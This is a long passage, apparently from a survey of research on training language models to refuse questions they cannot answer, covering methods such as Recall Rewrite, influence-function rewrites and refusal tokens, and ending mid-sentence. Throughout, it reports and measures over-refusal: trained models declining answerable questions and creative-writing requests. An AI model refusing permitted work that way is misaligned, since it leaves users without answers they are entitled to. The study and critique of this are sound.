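Suppose the model gives "1875" a probability of 20% after "Louise Farrenc died in", other years a total of 60%, and "Paris" 10%. The method ignores "Paris" because it neither repeats nor contradicts the year, so the score for "1875" is $0.2/(0.2+0.6)=0.25$. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' scores, or 0.75 if every other word has a score of 1.

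The method removes the most uncertain quarter of claims in the whole dataset, and a language model joins the remaining claims. If every claim in a reply is uncertain, an apology replaces the reply. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary. The method would remove a quarter of the claims even if the model knew 95% of them.

In tests with two models and various mixtures of human-written data, UNIT-cut made replies more accurate in every comparison. The largest gain was for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose share of true claims in biographies rose from 49% to 70%. But a GPT-4o judge, which ignored whether the replies were true, rated that model's replies less informative in every setting.

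A second method, UNIT-ref, kept the whole human reply and added a list of the claims the model was unsure about. Models learned to produce such lists, but the lists separated false claims from true ones poorly. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left off, was 50–55%, where chance is 50%. Even with the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty score, it would rarely have exceeded 65%.

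### Testing whether the model recalls each claim

Recall Rewrite, the other new method from Becker and colleagues, questions the model directly:

1. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, splits the human reply into claims. It sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, and keeps them automatically.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, trying not to give away the answer.
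3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini marks each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.
5. It removes the unknown claims from the reply and changes as little else as possible. If too little is left, it substitutes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the number of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$. A claim counts as known if

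$$|\{j:e_j\ge 1\}|\ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad |\{j:d_j\ge 1\}|\le 2.$$

At least two of the five questions must get a supporting answer, because a single question might give the answer away. At most two may get a contradicting answer, which allows for vague questions that have several right answers.

One volunteer had written that dark matter is thought to make up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The researchers tested this claim on Qwen 3 4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. All ten of the model's answers to the five questions said 27%. Every question got contradicting answers and none got a supporting one, so the claim failed both conditions. The rewritten reply still explains what dark matter is but leaves out its share. The removed claim was true, but the model had apparently confused it with dark matter's share of all mass and energy, which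 is about 27%.

The rule can also reject a fact that the model mostly recalls. Seven of ten answers supported the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and nine gave the right year. But the questions asked for both the city and the year, and three of them each got one answer with the wrong city. The rule allows at most two contradicting questions, so the rewriter removed the claim. It kept a nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, which got only four supporting answers but no contradicting ones.

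This rule classed 21% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the volunteers' replies as unknown to Qwen 3 4B. Removing them turned 302 replies into refusals. More than a third of the other 3,165 had no claims removed, and half kept at least 97% of their length. As far as the training data goes, it is usually possible to remove only the unknown parts of a reply and keep the rest.

### What the trained models said

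The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data, then asked it to write 500 biographies and describe 500 subjects from WildHalu, a test that covers fields such as computing and finance and includes many subjects without a Wikipedia page. Software checked the claims in each reply. The numbers of false claims below are estimated from the number and share of supported claims.

**500 biographies**

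| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human replies | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 39.9 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 76.4 |

**500 WildHalu subjects**

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | FActScore |
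|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human replies | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 74.4 |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 | 74.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 | 78.3 |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 79.4 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.1 |

FLAME didn't help here. One likely reason is that it trains the model on the model's own mistakes, and a 4-billion-parameter model makes more of them than the 70-billion-parameter one Lin and colleagues used.

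Recall Rewrite has the highest FActScore on both tests, but much of its lead in biographies comes from how Becker and colleagues scored refusals. FActScore is the average share of supported facts per reply. Min and colleagues averaged only over the prompts a model answers, and warned that a model could raise its score by abstaining or giving fewer facts. Becker and colleagues instead counted each refusal as a fully supported reply, so a model that refused all 500 biographies would score 100.

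The 252 refusals contribute 50 of Recall Rewrite's 76 points. Under the original definition, its score would be about 52, compared with 34 for the model trained on the original replies. That comparison is still uneven, because Recall Rewrite mostly avoided the people who were hardest to describe accurately. For the 248 people whom both models described, the share of true claims was about 49% for the model trained on the original replies and 56% for Recall Rewrite.

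Compared with ordinary training, it also reduced the number of true claims, by about 2,500 in the biographies and 1,900 on WildHalu. It reduced false claims by about 7,000 in the biographies but only 1,300 on WildHalu, so the tradeoff is good for obscure people but doubtful for the better-known WildHalu subjects.

UNIT-cut comes closer to keeping the answer and removing only the unknown parts. It made about a third fewer false claims in biographies and a quarter fewer on WildHalu, with almost no change in the number of true claims. But it hardly ever refused, so it still wrote biographies of people it had no information about.

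For such people, Recall Rewrite's refusals were mostly sensible. It refused to describe 252 people, and the ordinarily trained model gave an answer for 248 of them. In 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. One of these described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. Only one of the 248, the biography of Brazil's president Lula, was mostly right. Recall Rewrite's refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. Eight of the 55 were for subjects that the ordinary model described mostly correctly, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the model's claims were true.

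The results were similar but smaller for OLMo 3 7B, an openly documented base model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human replies | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 35.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 56.6 |
| Official release | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4 |

On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 77.9% to 82.7%. It also increased refusals from 6 to 40 and produced about 1,100 fewer true claims. The official release, which had much more training data and two further stages of training, reached 78.5%. In biographies, the official release both refused more and stated more true facts than Recall Rewrite. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 biographies, about as many as Recall Rewrite, but made 6,100 supported claims,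 more than twice Recall Rewrite's total. These comparisons suggest that a model can refuse often without its remaining answers being as sparse as Recall Rewrite's, though they don't isolate a cause.

### Refusing questions with no answer

The researchers also used UnknownBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows how Qwen 3 4B's results changed when Recall Rewrite replaced ordinary training. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused with the share of its refusals that were for unanswerable questions.

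| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 67.4 → 68.7 |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 56.4 → 68.8 |
| Ordinary questions with invented nouns | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 58.0 → 69.9 |

The F1 scores improve, but the model refuses about twice as many answerable questions. Some of these refusals may be honest, since a small model may not know every answer. UnknownBench doesn't test whether the model knows the answers to the questions it refuses.

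### Changing only the share of known claims

Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims from answers and adds 302 refusals to the data. To separate these effects, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and 1,777 answers each. The sets differed only in which knowledge-dependent claims the answers contained. All of these claims were unknown to Qwen 3 4B in the first set, half in the second and none in the third.

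| Known share of claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported in biographies | WildHalu subjects refused | Share supported on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |

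Refusals to write a biography rose from 4 to 13 to 214, although every model had trained on the same number of refusals. The content of the *answers* therefore affects whether a model learns to refuse. An otherwise familiar biography may weaken the effect of refusals elsewhere in the data if the annotator includes a year that the model doesn't know.

A likely explanation is that the 302 refusals fell mostly on less familiar material. In the human replies they replaced, 61% of the knowledge-dependent claims were known to the model, compared with 82% in the other replies. When the answers contain only known claims, a lack of knowledge is a useful sign that the model should refuse. When the answers are full of unknown claims, that sign stops being useful, because the model is trained on far more confident statements about unfamiliar facts than refusals. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding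 that randomly placed refusals don't teach a model to refuse unfamiliar questions in particular.

Recall Rewrite's advantage in biographies seems to depend heavily on its refusals, and less on picking better claims to remove. In another experiment, the researchers kept the normal Recall Rewrite filter but included only 100 refusals in the training data, and the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. The share of supported claims in its biographies fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1%, and it made about 2,000 fewer true claims than UNIT-cut.

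The number of claims per answer was the only factor the researchers say they didn't control. Unknown claims were rarer, so the sets with more of them had shorter answers. Length alone probably doesn't explain the result. Going from 50% to 100% known claims added fewer than three claims per answer but 201 refusals, and there is no obvious reason why longer answers would teach a model to refuse.

A bigger gap is that the test has no setting between 50% and 100% known. The original human replies were already 79% known, and nearly all the change happened in that untested range. We therefore can't tell whether a developer has to remove every unknown claim or only most of them. The test also used only one base model and one dataset.

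### Mistakes and cost

Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 claims for Qwen 3 4B, some for poor reasons. For 19% of the removed claims, none of the ten answers contradicted the claim, but too few counted as supporting it. For example, GPT-5 mini did not count answers about "language models" as support for a claim about *large* language models.

The rewriter also made mistakes. It replaced 114 answers with refusals even though it had removed no more than a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims, and more than half of these answers contained code. In seven cases it had removed no claims. In one of those seven, the user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza.

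The trained model picked up the same habit, refusing 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions. Most were requests for creative writing, such as poems or a joke about a man who works at the US tax office. The refusals account for its entire loss on that test, since it did as well as the ordinary model on the other prompts. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. The researchers suggest never letting the rewriter refuse when it has removed no claims, which would prevent the pizza mistake but not most of the others.

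Processing the 3,468 examples cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, about 1.3 cents each. At the same rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, plus the computing for the base model to answer some 57 million questions twice each. Most of the fees went to writing the questions, which a developer could reuse for another base model. The new model would still have to answer them all, and the developer would have to pay again to check the answers and rewrite the replies.

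## How many "I don't know" examples are enough, and when does the model refuse too much?

Becker and colleagues trained two models on different datasets that contained the same 302 refusals, which made up the same share of each dataset. One model refused 4 of 500 biography requests and the other refused 214, so no single share of refusals can be right for every dataset. Other experiments vary the number of refusals.

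### Rewriting one reply in forty

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* trained four base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public SFT dataset. It then replaced 1,600 of the replies (2.5%) with stock refusals, left the prompts unchanged, and trained the original base models again on the edited data.

To choose the 1,600, they used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The score of an example $z$ is

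$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Here $f$ is the average log-probability the model gives to refusals of 300 test questions, most of them unanswerable, and $L(z)$ is its error on the training example $z$. The symbol $\nabla$ shows how each quantity responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the trained model. A high score means the example, as written, should make the model refuse more, and a low score means it should make the model refuse less. In one low-scoring example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original reply compares them anyway.

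The researchers rewrote the 1,600 highest-scoring replies in one version of the data, the 1,600 lowest-scoring in another, and 1,600 random ones in a third for comparison. The table shows the share of unanswerable test questions that the model trained on each version refused.

| Model | Original data | Random replies rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
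| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The better of the two chosen sets added 14 to 21 percentage points, while the same number of random rewrites added at most 6. The effect of 1,600 refusals therefore depends heavily on which prompts receive them. Many of the chosen prompts had no good answer, so a refusal suited them.

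Rewriting could also make the models refuse less, when the researchers replaced the chosen replies with eager agreement to comply. Deleting the same examples, or counting them double, had weak effects, sometimes the opposite of those intended. Deletion could be expected to do less than rewriting, since removing 1,600 examples leaves 62,400 others that teach much the same habits, whereas a rewritten example teaches a different one.

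The researchers also tried 800 and 3,200 rewrites (1.25% and 5% of the data). In both directions, the effect grew with the number of rewrites. Deleting or double-counting more examples did not consistently change the effect.

Over-refusal seems to have increased considerably, judging by the study's own scores, though the study describes the increase as minor. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions fell from 77% to 68% with the most effective rewrites. By a rough calculation, for every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, correct refusals rose from 47 to 63 and mistaken ones from 14 to 30, or about one extra mistaken refusal for each extra correct one. The trade-off was similar in the other three models. As with UnknownBench, some of the mistaken refusals may have been honest.

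No one checked what the models knew before rewriting the replies, either. The experiment shows how easily a developer can change the refusal rate, but not that the models became better at recognising gaps in their knowledge.

### From no unanswerable questions to half

*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the proportion much more widely, in an unusual setting. Its test gives a model profiles of four people, each with a photo, a voice recording and a short text. The user then supplies a cue, such as a new photo of someone, and asks about that person. In about half of the questions, the person isn't one of the four, and the model should say that it can't tell.

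The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that handles text, images and sound, with reinforcement learning, so the training contained no target responses to imitate. Software scored the model's own replies and rewarded correct answers and correct refusals. Across several runs, they varied the ratio of answerable to unanswerable training questions from 1:0 to about 1:1.

| Training | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | All questions handled correctly |
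|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 39.6% | 36.7% |
| No unanswerable questions | 43.0% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About half unanswerable | 24.3% | 63.0% | 43% |
| *Refusing everything* | 0% | 100% | 48% |

The last column combines the other two according to the number of test questions, 391 answerable and 359 unanswerable. The bottom row is hypothetical.

Training without unanswerable questions eliminated almost all the refusals the model made before training. Training with half of the unanswerable questions gave the best combined score, but the model answered fewer answerable questions correctly than before training. Oh and colleagues recommend about 0.6 to 0.8 unanswerable questions for each answerable one. At 0.6, the model answered about as many questions correctly as before training and still refused a substantial share of the unanswerable ones.

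Like Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate, the combined score rewards refusing everything. A model that did so would score higher than all of these runs. The researchers partly guard against this by also reporting how often the model refuses answerable questions.

The recommended ratio also depends on the training method. When the same researchers used SFT on 10,000 examples, about 37.5% of which had the person absent, the rate of correct refusals changed by less than 3 points in three of four models. In the fourth, it rose by 5 points, but it had fallen by 5 with only 1,000 examples. In reinforcement learning, the rewards mattered as much as the mixture. With the ratio fixed at 1:0.6, the rate of correct refusals ranged from 8% to 29%, depending on how many points the model gained or lost for each kind of reply.

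### Similar questions with opposite labels

Over-refusal can also come from "I don't know" examples that a developer has chosen carefully. Suppose a developer counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly at least five times in ten. The model gives the right year for Farrenc's death six times, and for the death of Emilie Mayer, another nineteenth-century composer, four times. The developer therefore trains it to answer the first question with the year and the second with "I don't know". But the questions are very similar and the model is about equally uncertain on both, so training it to refuse the second can make it refuse the first as well.

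Memorising the two names doesn't help the model with a third composer. As in the earlier worked example, the model can then apply only the overall refusal rate to new questions of this kind, so it will refuse many that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, by Zhu and colleagues, attributes over-refusal partly to this conflict and partly to the outdated labels described earlier. The two problems can compound each other. When the model learns to answer a question during training, that question comes to resemble the other known questions, but its target response is still a refusal. Training on it then teaches the model to refuse the kind of question it can answer.

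Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, considers both whether the model's replies are right and how certain they are, and uses a trial round of training to see how the model's knowledge changes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also cites a successor, GRAIT, which uses gradients (the changes each example would make to the model) to select examples and decide how much each should count.

However, opposite labels on similar questions are useful when the model can detect the difference between the questions. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had a larger model write about 2,000 questions on news from after its training cut-off, with refusals as target responses. They added about 2,000 questions on earlier news, with answers as target responses. The two sets differ only in the date of the news.

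The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ordinary chat examples plus various numbers of these refusals. Adding as few as 200 refusals made the model refuse more questions from TriviaQA, which are unrelated to recent news. With all 2,000, the refusal rate on those questions rose from about 0% to about 15%. This increase disappeared when the researchers added one answerable news question for each refusal.

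The same pattern appeared with CoCoNot, a dataset of about 10,000 requests that an assistant should decline for various reasons, including harm. The table covers incomplete requests, which lack information needed for an answer, and 379 requests that the assistant should answer even though they resemble ones it should decline.

| Added to the ordinary chat data | Incomplete requests refused | Acceptable look-alikes refused |
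|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 1% |
| 10,000 refusals | 92% | 32% |
| 10,000 refusals and 1,000 answered look-alikes | 87% | 18% |

Adding a thousand answered questions that resembled the refused ones removed almost half of the mistaken refusals, even though refusal examples still outnumbered them ten to one. When a question contains a date, an annotator can write such pairs of refused and answered questions without testing the model. The wording of the Farrenc and Mayer questions doesn't show which one the model can answer, so pairing them helps only if the model has some internal sign of which year it knows.

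### Adjusting the rate after training

A developer who trains with too many refusals doesn't have to start again. Jain and colleagues put a special marker at the start of every target response, one for refusals and another for answers. The model learns to produce a marker before its reply, and the marker strongly influences what follows. After training, the developer picks a threshold $T$, and the software inserts the refusal marker whenever

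$$P(\text{refusal marker}\mid\text{prompt})>T.$$

Raising the threshold reduces refusals. With markers, a developer can estimate the effect of each threshold from one pass through the model per test question, without generating the replies. Otherwise, the developer would have to train a separate model for each mixture of refusals and answers.

Training with the markers improved the model even before the threshold was lowered. With the 10,000 refusals and 1,000 look-alikes, the model refused 91% of incomplete requests, up from 87%, and 13% of acceptable look-alikes, down from 18%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 then raised these rates to 95% and 23%, which suits a developer who cares more about catching bad requests than about answering acceptable ones.

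The researchers also gave each of CoCoNot's five categories its own refusal marker. Lowering the threshold for two categories raised their refusal rates from 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%, while the refusal rate for similar but acceptable requests stayed at 12%. A developer could use this to make an assistant more cautious about missing information without making it more cautious about everything.

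The model's reply doesn't always match the marker. In one test, the model answered after 29 of 1,048 refusal markers and refused after 46 of 323 answer markers. Many of the mismatches came from requests for personal opinions, where the model said it had none and then summarised other people's.

A threshold can separate questions the model should answer from those it should refuse only if the refusal marker's probability differs between them. If training gives the marker the same probability for Farrenc's year and Mayer's, no threshold will make the model answer one and refuse the other. CoCoNot's categories are also based on the request rather than on what Llama 3 knows, so these results show control over the refusal rate but don't show control over honesty.

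### Telling honesty from silence

Suppose two models each receive 2,000 questions. Model A answers 5% of them with 99% accuracy, and Model B answers 80% with 90% accuracy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 99 | 1,440 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 160 |
| Refusals | 1,900 | 400 |
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |

If a report gave only the error rate, Model A would look ten times better than Model B, but it is nearly useless to most people who want answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, A scores $99-c$ and B scores $1{,}440-160c$, so B does better unless a wrong answer loses more than about 8.4 points.

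This comparison measures usefulness. To judge honesty, we need to know how many of the refused questions each model could have answered. Model A may have refused only questions it couldn't answer, or it may have refused many that it could. The table shows both possibilities, with Yang and colleagues' honesty score in the third column.

| | Questions the model could answer correctly | Of those, refused | Honesty score | Refusal Index |
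|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, if it knows little | 100 | 1 | 99% | Almost 1 |
| Model A, if it knows a lot | 1,500 | 1,401 | 53% | 0.58 |
| Model B | 1,500 | 60 | 82% | 0.90 |

Coverage and risk are identical in the first two rows, so they can't distinguish an honest refusal from a needless one.

The last column is a measure from Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. Their *Refusal Index* captures whether the questions a model is most likely to refuse are also the ones it is most likely to get wrong:

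$$\text{Refusal Index}=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(\operatorname{rank}(r_i),\operatorname{rank}(w_i)\bigr).$$

For question $i$, $r_i$ is the probability that the model refuses and $w_i$ is the probability that it would answer wrongly. The index is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so the researchers estimate the index from two rounds of questions:

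1. Put every question to the model and allow it to refuse.
2. Put the refused questions to it again, with an instruction to answer.
3. Count how many questions fall into each combination of refused or answered, and right or wrong.
4. Find the correlation $\rho$ that best explains these counts, and convert it with $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$.

The fourth step assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which together follow a bell-shaped distribution. The model refuses when the refusal score passes one threshold and errs when the error score passes another. Making the model more cautious lowers the refusal threshold but doesn't change the correlation between the two scores.

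Refusing at random reduces the number of wrong answers but leaves risk unchanged. If a model that gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong refuses half of all questions at random, it gives only about 20 wrong answers. A developer who counts false answers per 100 questions asked would report that hallucinations had halved, but the Refusal Index would be 0.

Pan and colleagues gave models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the prompts greatly changed five models' refusal rates but usually had little effect on the index. The typical spread was 39% of the average for the refusal rate and 9% for the index, though the index's spread was 23% for Gemma 3 12B. Telling a model to be careful therefore made it refuse more without making it much better at choosing what to refuse.

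On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five models scored between 0.36 and 0.54, well below Model B's 0.90. The average fell to 0.32 when half the questions came with a passage that didn't contain the answer. Across 16 models, the developer predicted the index better than size or accuracy did, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest. This suggests that training methods matter, though it doesn't show which parts made the difference.

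The index doesn't measure how often a model refuses, so a model could score high while answering almost nothing, as Model A does if it knows little. It can also be unstable when a model answers few questions. If the better-informed version of Model A had made two mistakes instead of one in its 100 answers, its index would fall from 0.58 to about 0.52. Evaluators still need coverage and risk to see what a user would get.

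### What models trained to refuse give up

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether refusal training improves a model's choices about when to refuse or only makes it refuse more. Models answered questions about the video game *Minecraft* and could search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. The copy contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 were about later additions to the game, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides.

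To refuse correctly, a model had to admit that it lacked the information. Qwen3 32B instead said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item. The researchers counted this as a failure because an old wiki can't show that an item doesn't exist today, so the model had no way to know.

Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to refuse when appropriate. The training raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. They found the same pattern in two similar models and concluded that such training moves models along the existing trade-off between refusing and answering without improving it.

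The results for ordinary models make the price look steep:

| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly refused | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without thinking | 83.3% | 95.7% |

Gemma's refusal rate on unanswerable questions was 6 percentage points lower than Trust-Align's, but it attempted more than twice as many of the answerable ones. Gemma is about ten times as large, so the comparison doesn't show what a 3-billion-parameter model could achieve. But the researchers found no significant link between size and correct refusals across the 20 models with public weights.

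Unlike the special training, search results led models to refuse correctly more often and usually to attempt more of the answerable questions too. The researchers tested 27 models, some both with and without thinking, which made 40 combinations. When the models received five passages from the wiki, the average rate of correct refusals rose from 17% to 56%, and attempts at answerable questions increased in 33 of the 40 combinations. The passages probably help because a model can check the question against them. If they list every kind of horse armour except copper, the model can see that copper is missing, whereas a model that answers from memory has no such list to check.

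### False refusals from ordinary instruction tuning

A model may refuse too much even if nobody deliberately trained it to refuse. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic puzzles in which a conclusion was definitely true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

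The researchers then took the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed the option. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if a share $\alpha$ of these puzzles was within the models' ability and they guessed at the rest,

$$\alpha+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)=0.66,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=0.32.$$

By this estimate, the models could have worked out the answer in about a third of the cases where they replied "Unknown". They still used the option selectively. They chose it 85% of the time on puzzles that really had no answer, and adding it to ordinary multiple-choice exams made little difference.

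Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 to see where the habit comes from. In the two smallest models, on the harder of the two puzzle sets, instruction tuning added 0.8 to 1.5 points of false "Unknown" replies for each point of accuracy it gained. The researchers suggest that the models can't learn to tell problems with no solution from problems that are merely too hard for them, because the target response is the same for both. An annotator could show the difference by writing "The facts given don't settle this" when a problem has no solution and "I can't work this out" when it is too hard.

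In the two larger models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, instruction tuning still improved accuracy but added few false refusals.

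## Does the learned refusal carry over to other kinds of questions?

Unanswerable questions are a convenient source of "I don't know" examples because an annotator can label them without testing the model. These questions might ask about an invented country ("What is the main export of Vorlandia?") or the far future ("Who will be mayor of Lyon in 2080?"), or they might rest on a false premise.

But these questions look different from ordinary ones, and a model may learn to refuse based on how a question looks. Suppose a dataset has 500 refusals, all for questions like these, and 5,000 ordinary questions with answers. A model could fit all of it by refusing whenever a question has an odd name, a distant date or an absurd premise, and answering everything else. It would then give a year for Farrenc's death whether or not it had learned the date, since nothing in that question looks odd. It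 would also refuse some questions it could answer. For example, it may well have learned who founded Zzyzx, a real settlement in California, but it would refuse to say because the name looks invented.

Some tests have the same weakness. UnknownBench, which *Stick to What You Know* used, puts invented nouns into some ordinary questions. A model could do well on these questions just by spotting the strange words.

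### Two grounds for saying "I don't know"

A model can use its world knowledge to infer that it cannot answer a question, or it can detect its own uncertainty.

A model can infer that nobody yet knows who will be mayor of Lyon in 2080, because its training text implies roughly when people wrote it and that elections decide who becomes mayor. Annotators can make the same inference, so they find such questions easy to label. But no fact about the world implies that a particular model can't solve a hard maths problem, and other people may have solved many like it. To recognise that it can't solve the problem, the model has to rely on some internal sign of uncertainty, such as spreading probability over many answers without giving any of them a high one.

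The question of when Farrenc died is more like the maths problem, because the date is on record. A model might infer from her obscurity that it probably can't give the year correctly, but the same inference would make it refuse for a minor composer whose dates it can give. Questions without answers therefore mainly train a model to infer when to refuse. To connect refusal with uncertainty, the training data must also include ordinary questions that this particular model gets wrong.

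### How a model recognises a name

Models seem to have an internal signal for whether they know much about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

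They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. For each feature $j$ they calculated

$$s_j=\min_t\left(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}-f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\right),$$

where $f_{j,t}$ is the share of names of type $t$ on which the feature is active. A high score means that the feature responds to unknown names much more than to known ones, for all four types. The top feature in the smaller model was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A counterpart for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

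The features for unknown names seem to respond to more than odd names, such as the misspelled ones. Most of the unknown names in the data belonged to real people, places and works, and the features were also more active on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training cut-off.

To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues changed them artificially in the 2-billion-parameter chat model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's influence cut refusals sharply. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

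These effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The boost was about twice the size of the model's total activity at that point, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of how large its effect normally is.

The researchers found the features in the base model, before it had been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to refuse based on a signal it already had. If the same signal covers films and songs, training a model to refuse questions about unknown films may also lead it to refuse questions about unknown songs.

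Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar division. The pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones changed little with fine-tuning, but the pattern for refusing did change. They studied safety refusals, so their result supports this account only indirectly.

### Refusing by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, seems to refuse by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the text has the form of a user's question to an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names increase this group's activity, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it.

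Outside the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about the sport of one Michael Batkin, an unknown name, with "pickleball". In the chat format it apologised and said it had no definite record of him. Researchers tested the account by changing the features:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | None | Refuses |
| | "Known answer" boosted | Names a seemingly random sport |
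| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | None | "Basketball" |
| | "Known answer" suppressed | Sometimes replies with a word that suggests doubt |
| | "Unfamiliar name" boosted | Does not refuse |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy. | None | Names a famous paper he didn't write |
| | "Known answer" and familiar-name features strongly suppressed | Refuses |

Boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not cause a refusal on the Jordan question, unlike in Gemma. Most of the changes also had to be large before they had an effect, so the account is probably incomplete.

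The Karpathy case matters most for training data. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name was familiar enough to weaken the model's default refusal, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. It then gave a plausible paper from his field. The same could happen with Farrenc. A model trained on a lot of text about her symphonies may treat her as familiar and give a year it never learned. Examples about people unfamiliar to the model wouldn't correct this.

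### Wrong answers about familiar names

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests whether learned refusals carry over between errors about unfamiliar subjects and errors about familiar ones. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, an error the paper calls *unassociated*. Barack Obama's name appears so often with Chicago that a model may give the city as his birthplace, an error the paper calls *associated*.

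To sort real errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Let $P$ be its probabilities for the next word before the block, $P'$ its probabilities afterwards, and $M$ the average of the two. The change is

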